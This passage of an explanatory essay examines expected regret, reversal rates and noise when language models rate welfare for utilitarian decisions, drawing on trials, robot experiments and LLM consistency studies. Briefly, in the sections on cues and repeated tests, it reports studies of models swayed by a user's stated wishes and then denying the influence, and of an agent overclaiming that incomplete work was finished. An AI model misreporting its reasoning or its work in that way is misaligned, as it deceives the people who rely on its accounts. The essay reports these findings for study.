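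The judges were generally better at ranking these systems than at matching the human scores. For GPT-4o's judgements of empathy, consistency was 0.84 but absolute agreement was only 0.29. GPT-4o's empathy scores were on average 0.82 points higher than the human scores. That is nearly as large as the gap between the models that humans rated most and least empathetic, which had average scores of 4.60 and 3.62. The consistency figure is also uncertain because it is based on only nine systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

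For a choice between two options, consistency is usually the relevant version of reliability. If GPT-4o scores both options and each has the same number of ratings, its tendency to score high raises both totals equally and doesn't affect the choice. Absolute agreement matters when a person scores one option and a model scores the other, or when the winner also has to beat a fixed standard, such as the 12 points of welfare that the care home's money could buy elsewhere. Because a utilitarian choice compares sums, the totals have to be consistent, not just the individual ratings.

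On safety, the judges did poorly even at consistency, with coefficients between 0.26 and 0.69, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet assess it reliably. Part of the reason may be the narrow range of scores. The nine models' average human scores ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 on safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 on guidance. The judges' scores for individual replies were closer to the human scores on safety than on guidance, with an average squared error of 0.45 to 0.55 compared with 0.92 to 1.51. When nearly all scores are close to 5, there is little room for error, but the true differences are also small and hard to detect. A judge with a low coefficient on safety might still be able to distinguish the worst model from the best, which were half a point apart. It would have almost no chance of distinguishing GPT-4o from GPT-4o-mini, whose human averages were 4.96 and 4.95.

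## How much welfare does a reversal cost?

When the care home funds the outing instead of the sitting room, it loses 3 points of welfare, the difference between the two options. If the sitting room were better by only a tenth of a point, the same mistake would lose a tenth of a point. Both mistakes add equally to the reversal rate, but a utilitarian cares about how much welfare each one loses.

Decision theorists use the word *regret* for the welfare lost by picking an option other than the best one. With two options, the regret of a single run is either 0 or Δ. Its average over many runs is the *expected regret*:

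expected regret = Δ × probability of a reversal = Δ × Φ(−Δ/s)

If a procedure picks the option with the lower total welfare with probability p, its average welfare is (1 − p) times the higher total plus p times the lower one. This equals the higher total minus pΔ, where Δ is the difference between the totals. Manski (2019) derives this first step in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, following the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in 1939 judging statistical tests by the welfare they produce. The second step uses the normal reversal formula. For the care home, average welfare is 0.856 × 12 + 0.144 × 9 ≈ 11.57, or 0.43 points below the 12 that a perfect rater would achieve.

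The table keeps the noise of the difference at 2.83 points and changes only the margin:

| True margin | Chance of a reversal | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 2.1 | 23% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.07% | 0.01 |

Expected regret is small for tiny margins because each mistake costs little, and small for large margins because mistakes are rare. To find the peak, write x for Δ/s, so that expected regret is s × xΦ(−x). As x grows, this changes at a rate proportional to

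Φ(−x) − xφ(x)

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The first term is the effect of making each mistake more costly, and the second is the effect of making mistakes rarer. They balance at x ≈ 0.75, where reversals occur about 23% of the time and expected regret is about 0.17s. The care home, with a ratio of 1.06, is fairly close to this worst case.

The peak average loss can be used to set a noise limit that holds for any margin between the two plans. If the home accepts an average loss of at most 0.25 points per choice, s can be at most 1.47 and the rating noise at most 0.52. Capping the chance of a reversal can't produce such a limit, because any amount of noise reverses nearly half of choices when the margin is small enough.

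The figure of 0.17s assumes normal errors that average zero. If the errors average zero but can have any distribution, the Chebyshev limit on reversals implies that expected regret is at most s/2, or 1.41 points for the care home. If the errors are biased, no multiple of s is a safe limit on expected regret. The rater that put the fourth resident's loss at −5 reverses 64% of choices and loses an average of 1.9 points per choice. Without random noise, it would lose 3 points every time. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, found a similar effect in calculations with flawed prediction models. The worst-case regret was sometimes lower with a finite sample than with unlimited data, because random errors occasionally moved a prediction back to the correct side of a decision threshold.

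With several rivals, expected regret is the sum of the points by which each rival trails the best option, multiplied by that rival's chance of being chosen. Adding the music session, which also trails by 3 points, raises the chance of a reversal to 23% and the expected regret to about 0.7 points.

### Choosing between medical treatments

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two treatments in a trial. Many adopt a new treatment only if it does better by a *statistically significant* amount. A common version of this rule allows a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, and a 20% chance of missing one that is better by some chosen amount.

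These error rates don't measure how much welfare each mistake loses. In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski (2019) imagines a cancer that patients survive for an average of one year under the standard treatment. A new treatment would give them either four months or five years. If it is worse, the usual test has a 5% chance of an error that loses eight months of life, for an expected regret of 1/30 of a year. If it is better, the test has a 20% chance of an error that loses four years, for an expected regret of 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger of these regrets to 1/5 of a year.

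An alternative is to choose whichever treatment did better in the trial, however small the difference, just as the care home picks the plan with the higher total. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov compared this rule with a significance test for a trial with 145 patients per treatment, where each patient's treatment either succeeds or fails. Manski reports that the largest expected regret across all possible pairs of success rates was 0.01 for this rule and 0.05 for the test. This means the test could lower the average success rate by up to 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the simpler rule.

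Manski reports that the simpler rule's regret peaks when success rates differ by about 0.03, with an error probability of about 0.35. But when success rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/145) ≈ 0.059, and the normal approximation then puts the peak at a difference of about 0.044, with an error probability of 0.23. The maximum regret of 0.01 does match the approximation, since 0.17 × 0.059 ≈ 0.01.

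An exact calculation in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2020) also supports the approximation. In that calculation, the peak for 100 patients per treatment is at death rates of 52.7% and 47.3%, with an error probability of 0.226. The approximation gives the same error probability and a difference in death rates of 5.3 percentage points instead of 5.4. The peak location reported for 145 patients is therefore probably a mistake, though it doesn't affect the comparison between the rules.

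The 2020 paper also works through a trial of the size used to test one COVID-19 treatment, with 100 patients on standard care and 99 on the new drugs. Standard care has a death rate of 25%:

| Death rate with new treatment | Wrong choices, significance test | Wrong choices, better performer | Expected extra deaths per 1,000 patients, test | Expected extra deaths per 1,000 patients, better performer |
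|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57% | 4% | 57 | 4 |
| 20% | 87% | 21% | 43 | 11 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.2 | 10 |

Adopting a new treatment only if it passes a one-sided 5% test protects patients well against a harmful treatment, but loses a lot of welfare when the new treatment is better. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, calculates that the test's maximum regret is about five times that of simply picking the better performer. Since maximum regret shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of patients, the test needs about 25 times as many patients to achieve the same maximum regret.

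A care home that already runs the outing could be similarly cautious and switch to the sitting room only if the sitting room's observed lead is significant at the 5% level, which requires a lead of 4.65 points. If the sitting room were really better by 3 points, the home would wrongly keep the outing 72% of the time, and its expected regret would rise from 0.43 to 2.2 points. If the outing were really better by 3 points, the rule would lower expected regret from 0.43 to 0.01.

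Such caution makes sense when there is independent evidence that the current plan is good. Manski and Tetenov accept that deferring to standard care can be reasonable when it is known to work well, but point out that standard care for COVID-19 had developed in an emergency and had not been shown to work well. Unless switching would itself reduce welfare, a utilitarian has no reason to favour a plan merely because it came first.

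### Do reversals between near-equal options matter?

If two treatments' average outcomes differ by at most a small amount ε, even a rule that always picks the worse treatment comes within ε of the best result. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, therefore suggest setting ε to the smallest difference that matters to doctors and making trials large enough to keep expected regret below ε. They cite a trial of an ointment for preventing infection, where the smallest difference of interest was 5 percentage points.

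This argument applies especially well to utilitarianism, under which only welfare can make one option better than another. If the sitting room is better than the outing by 0.1 points, a rater that picks the outing half the time does almost no harm.

Still, near-ties account for more of the lost welfare than this example suggests. For a rater with a reliability coefficient of 0.9, pairs less than half a standard deviation apart produce about 83% of all reversals and, on the same assumptions, about 58% of the lost welfare. Their share of the lost welfare is smaller because each of these reversals loses less welfare, but it is still more than half because there are so many of them.

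A rater with a reliability of 0.9 reverses 10% of choices but loses only 5% of the attainable gain, meaning the gain that a perfect rater would achieve over a coin toss. It achieves √0.9, or 95%, of that gain because the correlation between estimated and true differences is √ρ, where ρ is the reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, a rater reverses 25% of choices and loses 29% of the gain, so the share of gain lost is larger than the share of choices reversed.

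A more serious difficulty is that the procedure doesn't know which choices are near-ties. Two totals can be close because the options are about equally good, or because errors have hidden a large difference. Suppose, as before, that true differences between two plans are typically as large as the noise (τ = s = 2.83). After the ratings, the true difference has a mean m equal to half the observed lead and a standard deviation S of 2. The expected loss from choosing the leading plan is then

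S × φ(m/S) − m × Φ(−m/S)

| Observed lead | Chance that the choice is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.26 |
| 6.6 | 5% | 0.04 |

Expected loss is therefore highest when the observed margin is close to zero, even though it is lowest when the true margin is close to zero. In the first run of the care-home example, the outing leads by only 0.8 points, but the expected loss is 0.61 points, so the near-tie does not mean that the choice hardly matters. Collecting more ratings may be worthwhile in such a case.

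Frequent disagreement between runs is an equally ambiguous sign of how much welfare is lost. With the care home's usual noise and a margin of 0.42 points, 44% of choices reverse and the expected regret is 0.19 points. A much noisier rater, with s = 20, also reverses 44% of choices when the margin is 3 points, but the expected regret is 1.3 points.

Small losses also add up. If 1,000 care homes each face the usual choice, they lose about 430 points in total. In the medical examples the loss applies to every patient, so an expected regret of 0.012 in a population of 10,000 means 120 extra deaths on average. A difference that is negligible for one person may be large for a population, so a utilitarian who wants to ignore small differences has to apply the threshold to the total loss.

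If the homes' raters make independent errors, the combined loss will be close to 430 points. If all the homes use one model and share its error, there is an 86% chance that they all choose correctly and a 14% chance that they lose 3,000 points in total. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but a shared error makes a very large loss much more likely.

### The cost of switching

The analysis so far assumes that each choice is made once. A procedure that keeps re-rating its options can lose welfare by repeatedly changing course, and it then loses the most when the options are nearly tied.

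Suppose the totals of 12 and 9 are for one year. The home re-runs the procedure every year with fresh errors, adopts whichever plan wins, and loses 2 points to disruption whenever it changes plans. Successive runs disagree 25% of the time, so the home loses an average of 0.5 points a year to switching, slightly more than the average of 0.43 points it loses by sometimes picking the worse plan. If the margin between the plans is only 0.1 points, successive runs disagree half the time. The home then loses an average of 1 point a year to switching, about twenty times the 0.05 points it loses by sometimes picking the worse plan.

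A robot experiment shows how much welfare can be lost by switching between actions. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator that predicted the results of about 30 possible actions every half second. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the robot chose among them. It scored each action by a weighted sum of how close the action brought it to its goal, whether the action endangered the robot or anyone else, and how close the action brought it to the others. It then took the highest-scoring action.

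In an experiment described in Alan Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), a robot tried to stop proxy humans, played by other robots, from driving into a virtual hole they could not detect. When there was one proxy human, the robot always reached it in time to divert it. When the team added a second at the same distance from the hole, the robot saved one proxy human in 16 of 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

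The robot had enough time to save at least one proxy human, but in the failed runs it started towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither in time. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this to the half-second cycle, which let the robot change its decision continually. Since the two rescues were about equally valuable, going to the "wrong" proxy human first would have lost almost no welfare, but moving back and forth left the robot too late to save either.

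Winfield and colleagues' experiment shows that a tie between scores can lead to a failed rescue if the procedure reconsiders before it has finished acting. The failures came when the scores favoured neither proxy human. Winfield and colleagues think random variation helped, because the robots never started at exactly the same positions and times. The simulator therefore sometimes detected danger to one proxy human first, and the robot had time to complete that rescue before turning to the other. The experiment doesn't show that noisy ratings caused the switching, because it did not measure rating noise.

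### Should large losses count for more?

Expected regret is the same for a 14.4% chance of losing 3 points and a 0.144% chance of losing 300 points. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) argue that a planner may reasonably want to penalise large losses more than proportionally, and they propose averaging the square of regret. On that measure, the first risk scores 1.3 and the second about 130.

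In Kitagawa and colleagues' main example, a treatment has a true benefit of 1 and the planner sees one estimate of it with noise of 1. If the planner treats everyone when the estimate is positive and nobody otherwise, there is a 16% chance of losing the whole benefit. Under their rule, the planner instead treats a share of the population that rises with the estimate. This raises the average regret from 0.159 to 0.209, but lowers the average squared regret from 0.159 to 0.113 and the chance of losing more than 95% of the benefit from 16% to 1.4%. Small changes in the data also affect the decision less. If a trial produces 100 successes and 99 failures, the planner treats 54% of people, and if one success becomes a failure, the planner treats 46%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the same change would switch the decision from treating everyone to treating nobody.

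Squaring regret can change the decision even when the planner must choose one option outright. Suppose there is a 90% chance that plan A is better by 1 point and a 10% chance that plan B is better by 8. Choosing A has an expected regret of 0.8, compared with 0.9 for B, so a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare picks A. The average squared regret is 6.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so a planner who minimises it picks B.

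For that utilitarian, squaring regret is hard to justify. In Kitagawa and colleagues' example, it means accepting lower average welfare in exchange for less variation. If the welfare figures already reflect how bad a large loss is for the people who suffer it, squaring counts that badness twice. A planner has a stronger case for squaring if they have a separate reason to avoid disasters, or if they doubt the ratings most when the ratings imply extreme stakes. That planner would care whether the 1,000 care homes made independent mistakes or all made the same one.

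### Errors in proportion to the score

Another way to limit the loss starts from percentage errors. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies a programme in India in which health workers phone a limited number of mothers each week. A language model writes 20 candidate *reward functions*, pieces of code that set whose benefit a planning program prioritises. In one version of the method, the model then rates from 1 to 5 how well each candidate serves each of the organisers' aims, such as reaching mothers with low incomes. A formula combines the ratings, and its utilitarian version picks the candidate with the highest sum.

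Suppose that every rating lies between α times and 1/α times the correct value, where α is at most 1. Verma and colleagues prove that the chosen candidate's true total falls short of the best one's by at most a fraction 1 − α². For sums, the argument is short:

- The chosen candidate's estimated total is at least as high as the best candidate's.
- The best candidate's estimated total is at least α times its true total.
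- The chosen candidate's estimated total is at most 1/α times its true total.
- So the chosen candidate's true total is at least α² times the best candidate's.

With α = 0.9, the welfare loss is at most 19%. This bound holds for any number of candidates and doesn't require errors to be independent or average zero, so it also applies to the shared errors that language models tend to make. But α has to hold for the least accurate rating. A single rating of 2 where the correct value is 1.5 lowers α to 0.75 and raises the bound to 44%.

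The bound is harder to apply to welfare because it requires every score to be positive. Suppose one plan gives someone 100 points and takes 105 from someone else, for a total of −5, while another plan gives one person 5 points. With α = 0.9, the rater could put the gain at 111 and the loss at 94.5, so the first plan would appear to be worth over 16 points and would be chosen. The result would be 10 points worse than under the second plan, a loss equal to 200% of that plan's total.

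Rating how well off people would be, instead of how much they would gain or lose, can make all the scores positive, but it weakens the guarantee. If the four care-home residents start with a total of 200 points of welfare, the totals become 212 for the sitting room and 209 for the outing. With α = 0.9, the guarantee then allows a loss of 40 points, even though choosing the wrong plan would lose only 3.

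## How noisy are language models when they rate moral cases?

The care-home example assumes a rating noise of 1 point. Anyone who uses a language model as the rater has to find out the actual noise. The most direct evidence would come from asking the model many times how an action would affect each person's welfare. But researchers have mostly measured how often a model changes its verdict on a question such as who is to blame in a quarrel or which of two answers is better. They call such a change a "flip" but define flips in different ways, so their percentages can't be compared without conversion.

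### Asking the same question again

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one. Each model judged every post three times at a temperature of 0.4 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words). The three verdicts were not all the same for 3.9% of posts with GPT-4.1, 6.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% with DeepSeek V3.

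Yagubyan's fifty-repeat test covered 29 tasks, each with two chatbot answers to compare, and verdicts were much less stable on some tasks than on others. An average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, but the medians were only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, both at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight tasks and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten, while each model went against its own majority more than 20% of the time on eight others. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so these figures include any effect of that order.

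Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to remove the randomness, but in Yagubyan's test it only lowered the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured the remaining randomness, which earlier research attributes to rounding differences and to how cloud servers batch requests. Four language models judged the same 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.16%, about 40 times as many. On a second set of 8,050 comparisons, the rates were 0.24% and 9.71%, a similar ratio. Some of the replies may have come from a server's cache, in which case the true rates are higher.

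Two runs of Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed 4.94% of the time on the first set. The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. For the other judges, that last figure was between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons got mixed verdicts, and much less in how often two runs disagreed on those comparisons.

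Several newer models have been steady in repeated tests:

- *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make clinical decisions that depended on ethical values. About 3% of repeated decisions went against the majority.
- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and an average of 2.3% of verdicts went against the majority.

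- *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that between 2% and 9% of repeated verdicts from leading models differed from the first one.

Disagreement in these tests tends to be over which of two neighboring verdicts applies. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 43 of the 69 cases where Claude Opus 4.8's verdict varied, the question was whether the agent had claimed to be finished or had merely failed to mention the gap.

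The newest model with relevant results is GPT-6 Astra. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed conversations in which the model had already given a moral verdict, often adding a remark that pressured it to change that verdict. The model changed its first verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. But the replays contained the earlier verdict and usually the reasoning behind it, so the result shows that the model sticks to a verdict it has given, not how often it would reach the same verdict from a fresh start.

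### What counts as a flip?

Take one case with two possible verdicts, and let f be the chance that a run goes against the model's more common verdict. If runs are independent, the same amount of instability produces four different figures:

| What the researchers count | Formula | Result when f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that go against the majority | f | 10% |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 2f(1 − f) | 18% |
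| Sets of three runs that are not unanimous | 3f(1 − f) | 27% |
| New runs that differ from the majority of three earlier runs | f + m − 2fm, where m = 3f² − 2f³ | 12% |

(In the last row, m is the chance that the majority of the three earlier runs is itself the less common verdict.)

Yagubyan uses the first measure, and Ayyagari uses the second, disagreement between re-runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the third for unaltered posts and the fourth for edited ones.

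The third measure is always one and a half times the second, whatever f is, so averages convert too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's range of 3.9% to 13.4% becomes a re-run disagreement of about 2.6% to 8.9%. (It is slightly higher if all three verdicts sometimes differ, which was rare.)

Yagubyan's average is harder to convert because 2f(1 − f) is not proportional to f. If f were 13.6% on every task, the re-run disagreement would be 23.5%. But Yagubyan reports an average f of 2.9% for the 14 easier tasks and 23.6% for the 15 harder ones. Converting each group separately gives at most about 21%, ignoring ties.

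Sauter and Schirmer (2026) use a fifth definition in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They ask a model about each story 60 times, change the story and ask again, and count a flip when the probability of choosing an action crosses one half. A fall from 51% to 49% therefore counts as a flip, but a fall from 95% to 55% does not.

As with re-run disagreement, none of these figures is a rate of reversals.

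### Why an average flip rate does not give a value of Δ/s

The normal formula turns a rate of 13.6% into a ratio of 1.10. Here Δ would be the model's own average lead for one answer, as in the scales fitted with Thurstone's law, and might differ from the true margin. Hardly any of Yagubyan's tasks have a ratio close to 1.10. The easier group's average rate corresponds to a ratio of 1.90 and the harder group's to 0.72.

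The error matters when someone uses the ratio to make a prediction. If every task had a ratio of 1.10, halving the noise would double the ratio to 2.20 and lower the average flip rate to 1.4%. With two groups at 1.90 and 0.72, halving the noise would lower the average only to about 3.9%, and nearly all the remaining flips would be in the harder group. Two groups are still a simplification. If a task has no flips in 50 trials, we know only that its ratio is fairly high, and it could be 3 or 30.

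Ayyagari's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are more uneven across comparisons. If all comparisons were equally difficult, the re-run disagreement of 4.94% would imply a ratio of about 1.95. On the comparisons where the judge's verdict ever changed between runs, disagreement was 39.6%, which implies a ratio of about 0.6 and means that more than a quarter of verdicts differed from the judge's usual one. The lower ratio is more relevant to a care home choosing between two similar plans.

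The average also depends on which cases the researchers choose. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and the same judges would have flipped less often on pairs with clearer winners.

### Changing the wording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model edit the Reddit posts while keeping the conflict the same. After superficial edits, such as removing one sentence or changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the original post. The researchers regard this as within the models' ordinary noise, because the three runs on an original post disagreed 8.3% of the time on average.

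Those two percentages use different measures, though. By the formulas in the table, a new run on an unchanged post should differ from the earlier majority verdict only 2.8% to 5.5% of the time, which is one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Superficial edits therefore seem to add some instability. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after these edits, while re-running the unchanged posts should have changed at most about 2.6%. DeepSeek V3 changed 8.2%, but its ordinary noise could explain that.

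Changing the narrator had a much larger effect. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping the first person but removing the forum's style and jargon changed 21.3%, for an average of 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. Verdicts changed most often where blame was unclear. Across all the edits, 54.0% of verdicts that no one was at fault changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party.

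Later models' answers have changed less when cases are paraphrased. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), fewer than 9% of clinical decisions changed when the researchers reworded a patient's values, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Decisions changed far more often, as they should, when the researchers reversed the values. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased scenarios, but ten scenarios are too few to tell a flip rate of 5% from one of 20%.

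*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, one of which asks whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Rewording did not reliably change how often four models put the living creature first. This is limited evidence of stability, because an overall rate can stay the same while individual choices change in opposite directions.

Numeric ratings are more informative than verdicts for a utilitarian procedure. Huang (2026) collected ratings for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* in the summer of 2026 from ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models rated two opposing actions for each of 20 moral dilemmas on a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Huang also varied the question's wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and which end of the scale meant good.

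When Huang repeated a question at a temperature of 1, all the answers were identical in 40% of cases, with a range of 9.5% to 78.5% across models and settings. Differences between versions of the question mattered more. Variation between repeats typically accounted for only 9.8% of the variance across versions. (This share appears to refer to averages of four or five answers, so a single answer would contain more of this noise.)

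Huang's main measure is the rating of one course of action minus the rating of the other, so its spread across versions of the question corresponds to s. The median spread was 0.139 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. If the errors are normally distributed, a model that rates one action 3 points above the other on average would reverse that order in about 1.5% of versions. With an average difference of 1 point, it would do so in about 24%.

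### Changing the form of the question

The designer of a procedure has to decide where to put the instructions and whether the model should explain its answer before or after giving it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested such choices on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. Verdicts from different structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. On the original posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt (a separate message that sets up the model's task) changed 22.5%.

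These rates are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for superficial edits, because the sample had a larger share of contested cases than the full set. It contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those are the most stable. Still, the effect of format is too large to ignore. It also affected models designed to reason at length, four of which changed 19.4% of verdicts on the same sample.

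Format can also shift verdicts in one direction. The models blamed the writer in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they received the post without instructions and replied with free-form advice. Running the models repeatedly in only one format would not reveal this difference.

Huang found an even larger effect in yes-or-no questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. The effect was 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that the wording decided every answer. It was small in dilemmas where the model's numeric ratings of the two actions were far apart, and largest where they were close.

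### Adding a remark

Real requests often include opinions and appeals, and these can change a model's moral choices much more than repeating the test does. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five models which of two groups to save from death, with one to ten people in each. Repeating the test changed the share of choices that favoured a given group by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence saying that the user would be really happy if the model favoured one group, changed it by 15.0 points. On two other sets of questions, repeats changed the shares by 1.7 and 2.5 points, and cues changed them by 17.7 and 12.3 points.

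A utilitarian has to count the user's happiness, but it could hardly outweigh a life, so most of this shift is error. Its direction is also hard to predict, since 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the life-saving test went against the cue. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal the cue's effect either. In 78% of the cases sampled from such backfires, the model's output identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

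Sauter and Schirmer made changes that are harder to classify. They described suffering more vividly, replaced strangers with family members, or spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule. Across 22 models, most of the shifts they found were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Family ties can matter in many moral theories, and spelling out a benefit may add new information. For a utilitarian, such a shift is an error only if the change to the story didn't alter the total effect on welfare.

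### Stable totals from unstable judgements

Unstable verdicts can still produce a stable overall result. Ayyagari used the comparisons to rank ten chatbots, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the top one, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs. Each chatbot's score averaged at least 500 verdicts, so random changes mostly cancelled out. But two chatbots with almost equal scores swapped places in four of the ten runs. With the less stable Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three differed between the two runs in more than half of all pairs.

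*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) similarly found that an identical re-run changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about a point. Asking the judge for a bare label moved the overall score by 4.09 points, because a change of setup can push many verdicts in the same direction. Errors might cancel in the same way in a welfare total that covers hundreds of separately rated people, but the care home has only eight ratings.

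Exam marking resembles a welfare total more closely, because a mark is the sum of many small judgements. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 geometry exams four times, each time out of 40 points and using 28 yes-or-no criteria. Two runs gave a student the same total 67.5% of the time, and the difference between runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If errors for different students are independent, 1.14 is also the value of s for comparing two students who are each marked once. The average of the four runs still differed from the human mark by 1.87 points on average. Some of that gap may be human error, and the rest is model error that re-running the marking would not reveal.

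### From verdicts to welfare ratings

Only a few studies have repeated numeric ratings often enough to estimate σ. In Yagubyan's test, the models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the standard deviation of an answer's score across runs was about 0.60 points. The average gap between competing answers was smaller, at 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so even at a gap of 0.36, the normal formula implies that a single pair of scores would rank the answers in the opposite order from the model's average scores about a third of the time.

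*Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate the morality of items from −10 to +10, in batches of ten. Ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of 2.49 points in one dataset and 2.38 in another, partly because the other items in the batch varied. The average rating of each item, based on roughly 15 ratings, still had a median reliability of 1.00.

The ratings closest to personal welfare come from *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), in which a model read people's written comments about an event and predicted the score each person had given their experience. Two runs agreed exactly for 87% of 11,020 responses, and nearly all the others differed by one point, which implies rating noise of only about 0.26 points. However, the predictions matched people's actual scores only 67% of the time. If the rest were off by at least one point, the typical error was at least 0.57 points,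 more than twice the noise estimated from re-running the model.

Predictions about individuals can also be much noisier with one model than with another. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted 340 people's answers to two survey questions, ten times each. The reliability coefficients across runs were 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, but between 0.97 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

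These studies use different scales and rate different things, so none of them supplies a value of σ for the care home. They do show how wide the range of plausible values is:

| Rating noise (σ) | Where a figure of this size comes from | Chance of a reversal in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Predicted experience scores | Under 0.01% |
| 0.60 | Quality scores for chatbot answers | 4% |
| 2.4 | Morality ratings from −10 to +10 | 33% |

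All three figures leave out errors that repeat on every run, so the real chances would probably be higher.

No one seems to have published a study in which they repeatedly asked a model how an action would affect each person's welfare and then checked the totals. Powdthavee's predictions are of how satisfied individual people are with their lives, but a utilitarian procedure needs estimates of how much an action would change each person's welfare. There also seem to be no such results for the models of late 2026. Most of the models in these studies have been superseded, and GPT-6 Astra's replayed verdicts are weak evidence of how noisy fresh numeric ratings would be.

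Besides measuring how much a repeated rating varies, a direct test would have to compare ratings with a trustworthy standard for the true effects, to expose errors the model makes repeatedly. It would also need ratings of several residents under both options, to show whether the model's errors about different residents go in the same direction, and whether its errors about one resident cancel when the procedure compares the sitting room with the outing.

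## What can be done when the margin is too small for the noise?

A care home that uses a language model as its rater can estimate the noise in its own comparison with a short check:

- Write several versions of the instructions that mean the same thing but differ in wording, format and the order of the plans and residents.
- Use each version to rate all eight effects afresh, without showing the model its earlier ratings.
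- Add up the ratings from each run and subtract the outing's total from the sitting room's.
- Calculate the standard deviation of these differences, which estimates s for a single run.
- Divide s by the square root of the number of runs to get the noise in the average difference, and compare the average difference with both figures.

Suppose eight runs give differences of −0.8, 3.2, 5.9, 1.4, 6.1, −1.9, 4.3 and 2.6. Their average is 2.6 and their standard deviation is 2.92. A single run is too noisy to trust, because its typical error is larger than the average lead. Averaging all eight reduces the noise to 2.92/√8 ≈ 1.03, and the lead is 2.5 times that. If all the error varies between runs, and no true difference was more likely than another beforehand, there is about a 2% chance that the outing is better.

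The home should measure the spread of the differences rather than the spread of each total, because errors that raise both totals equally cancel.

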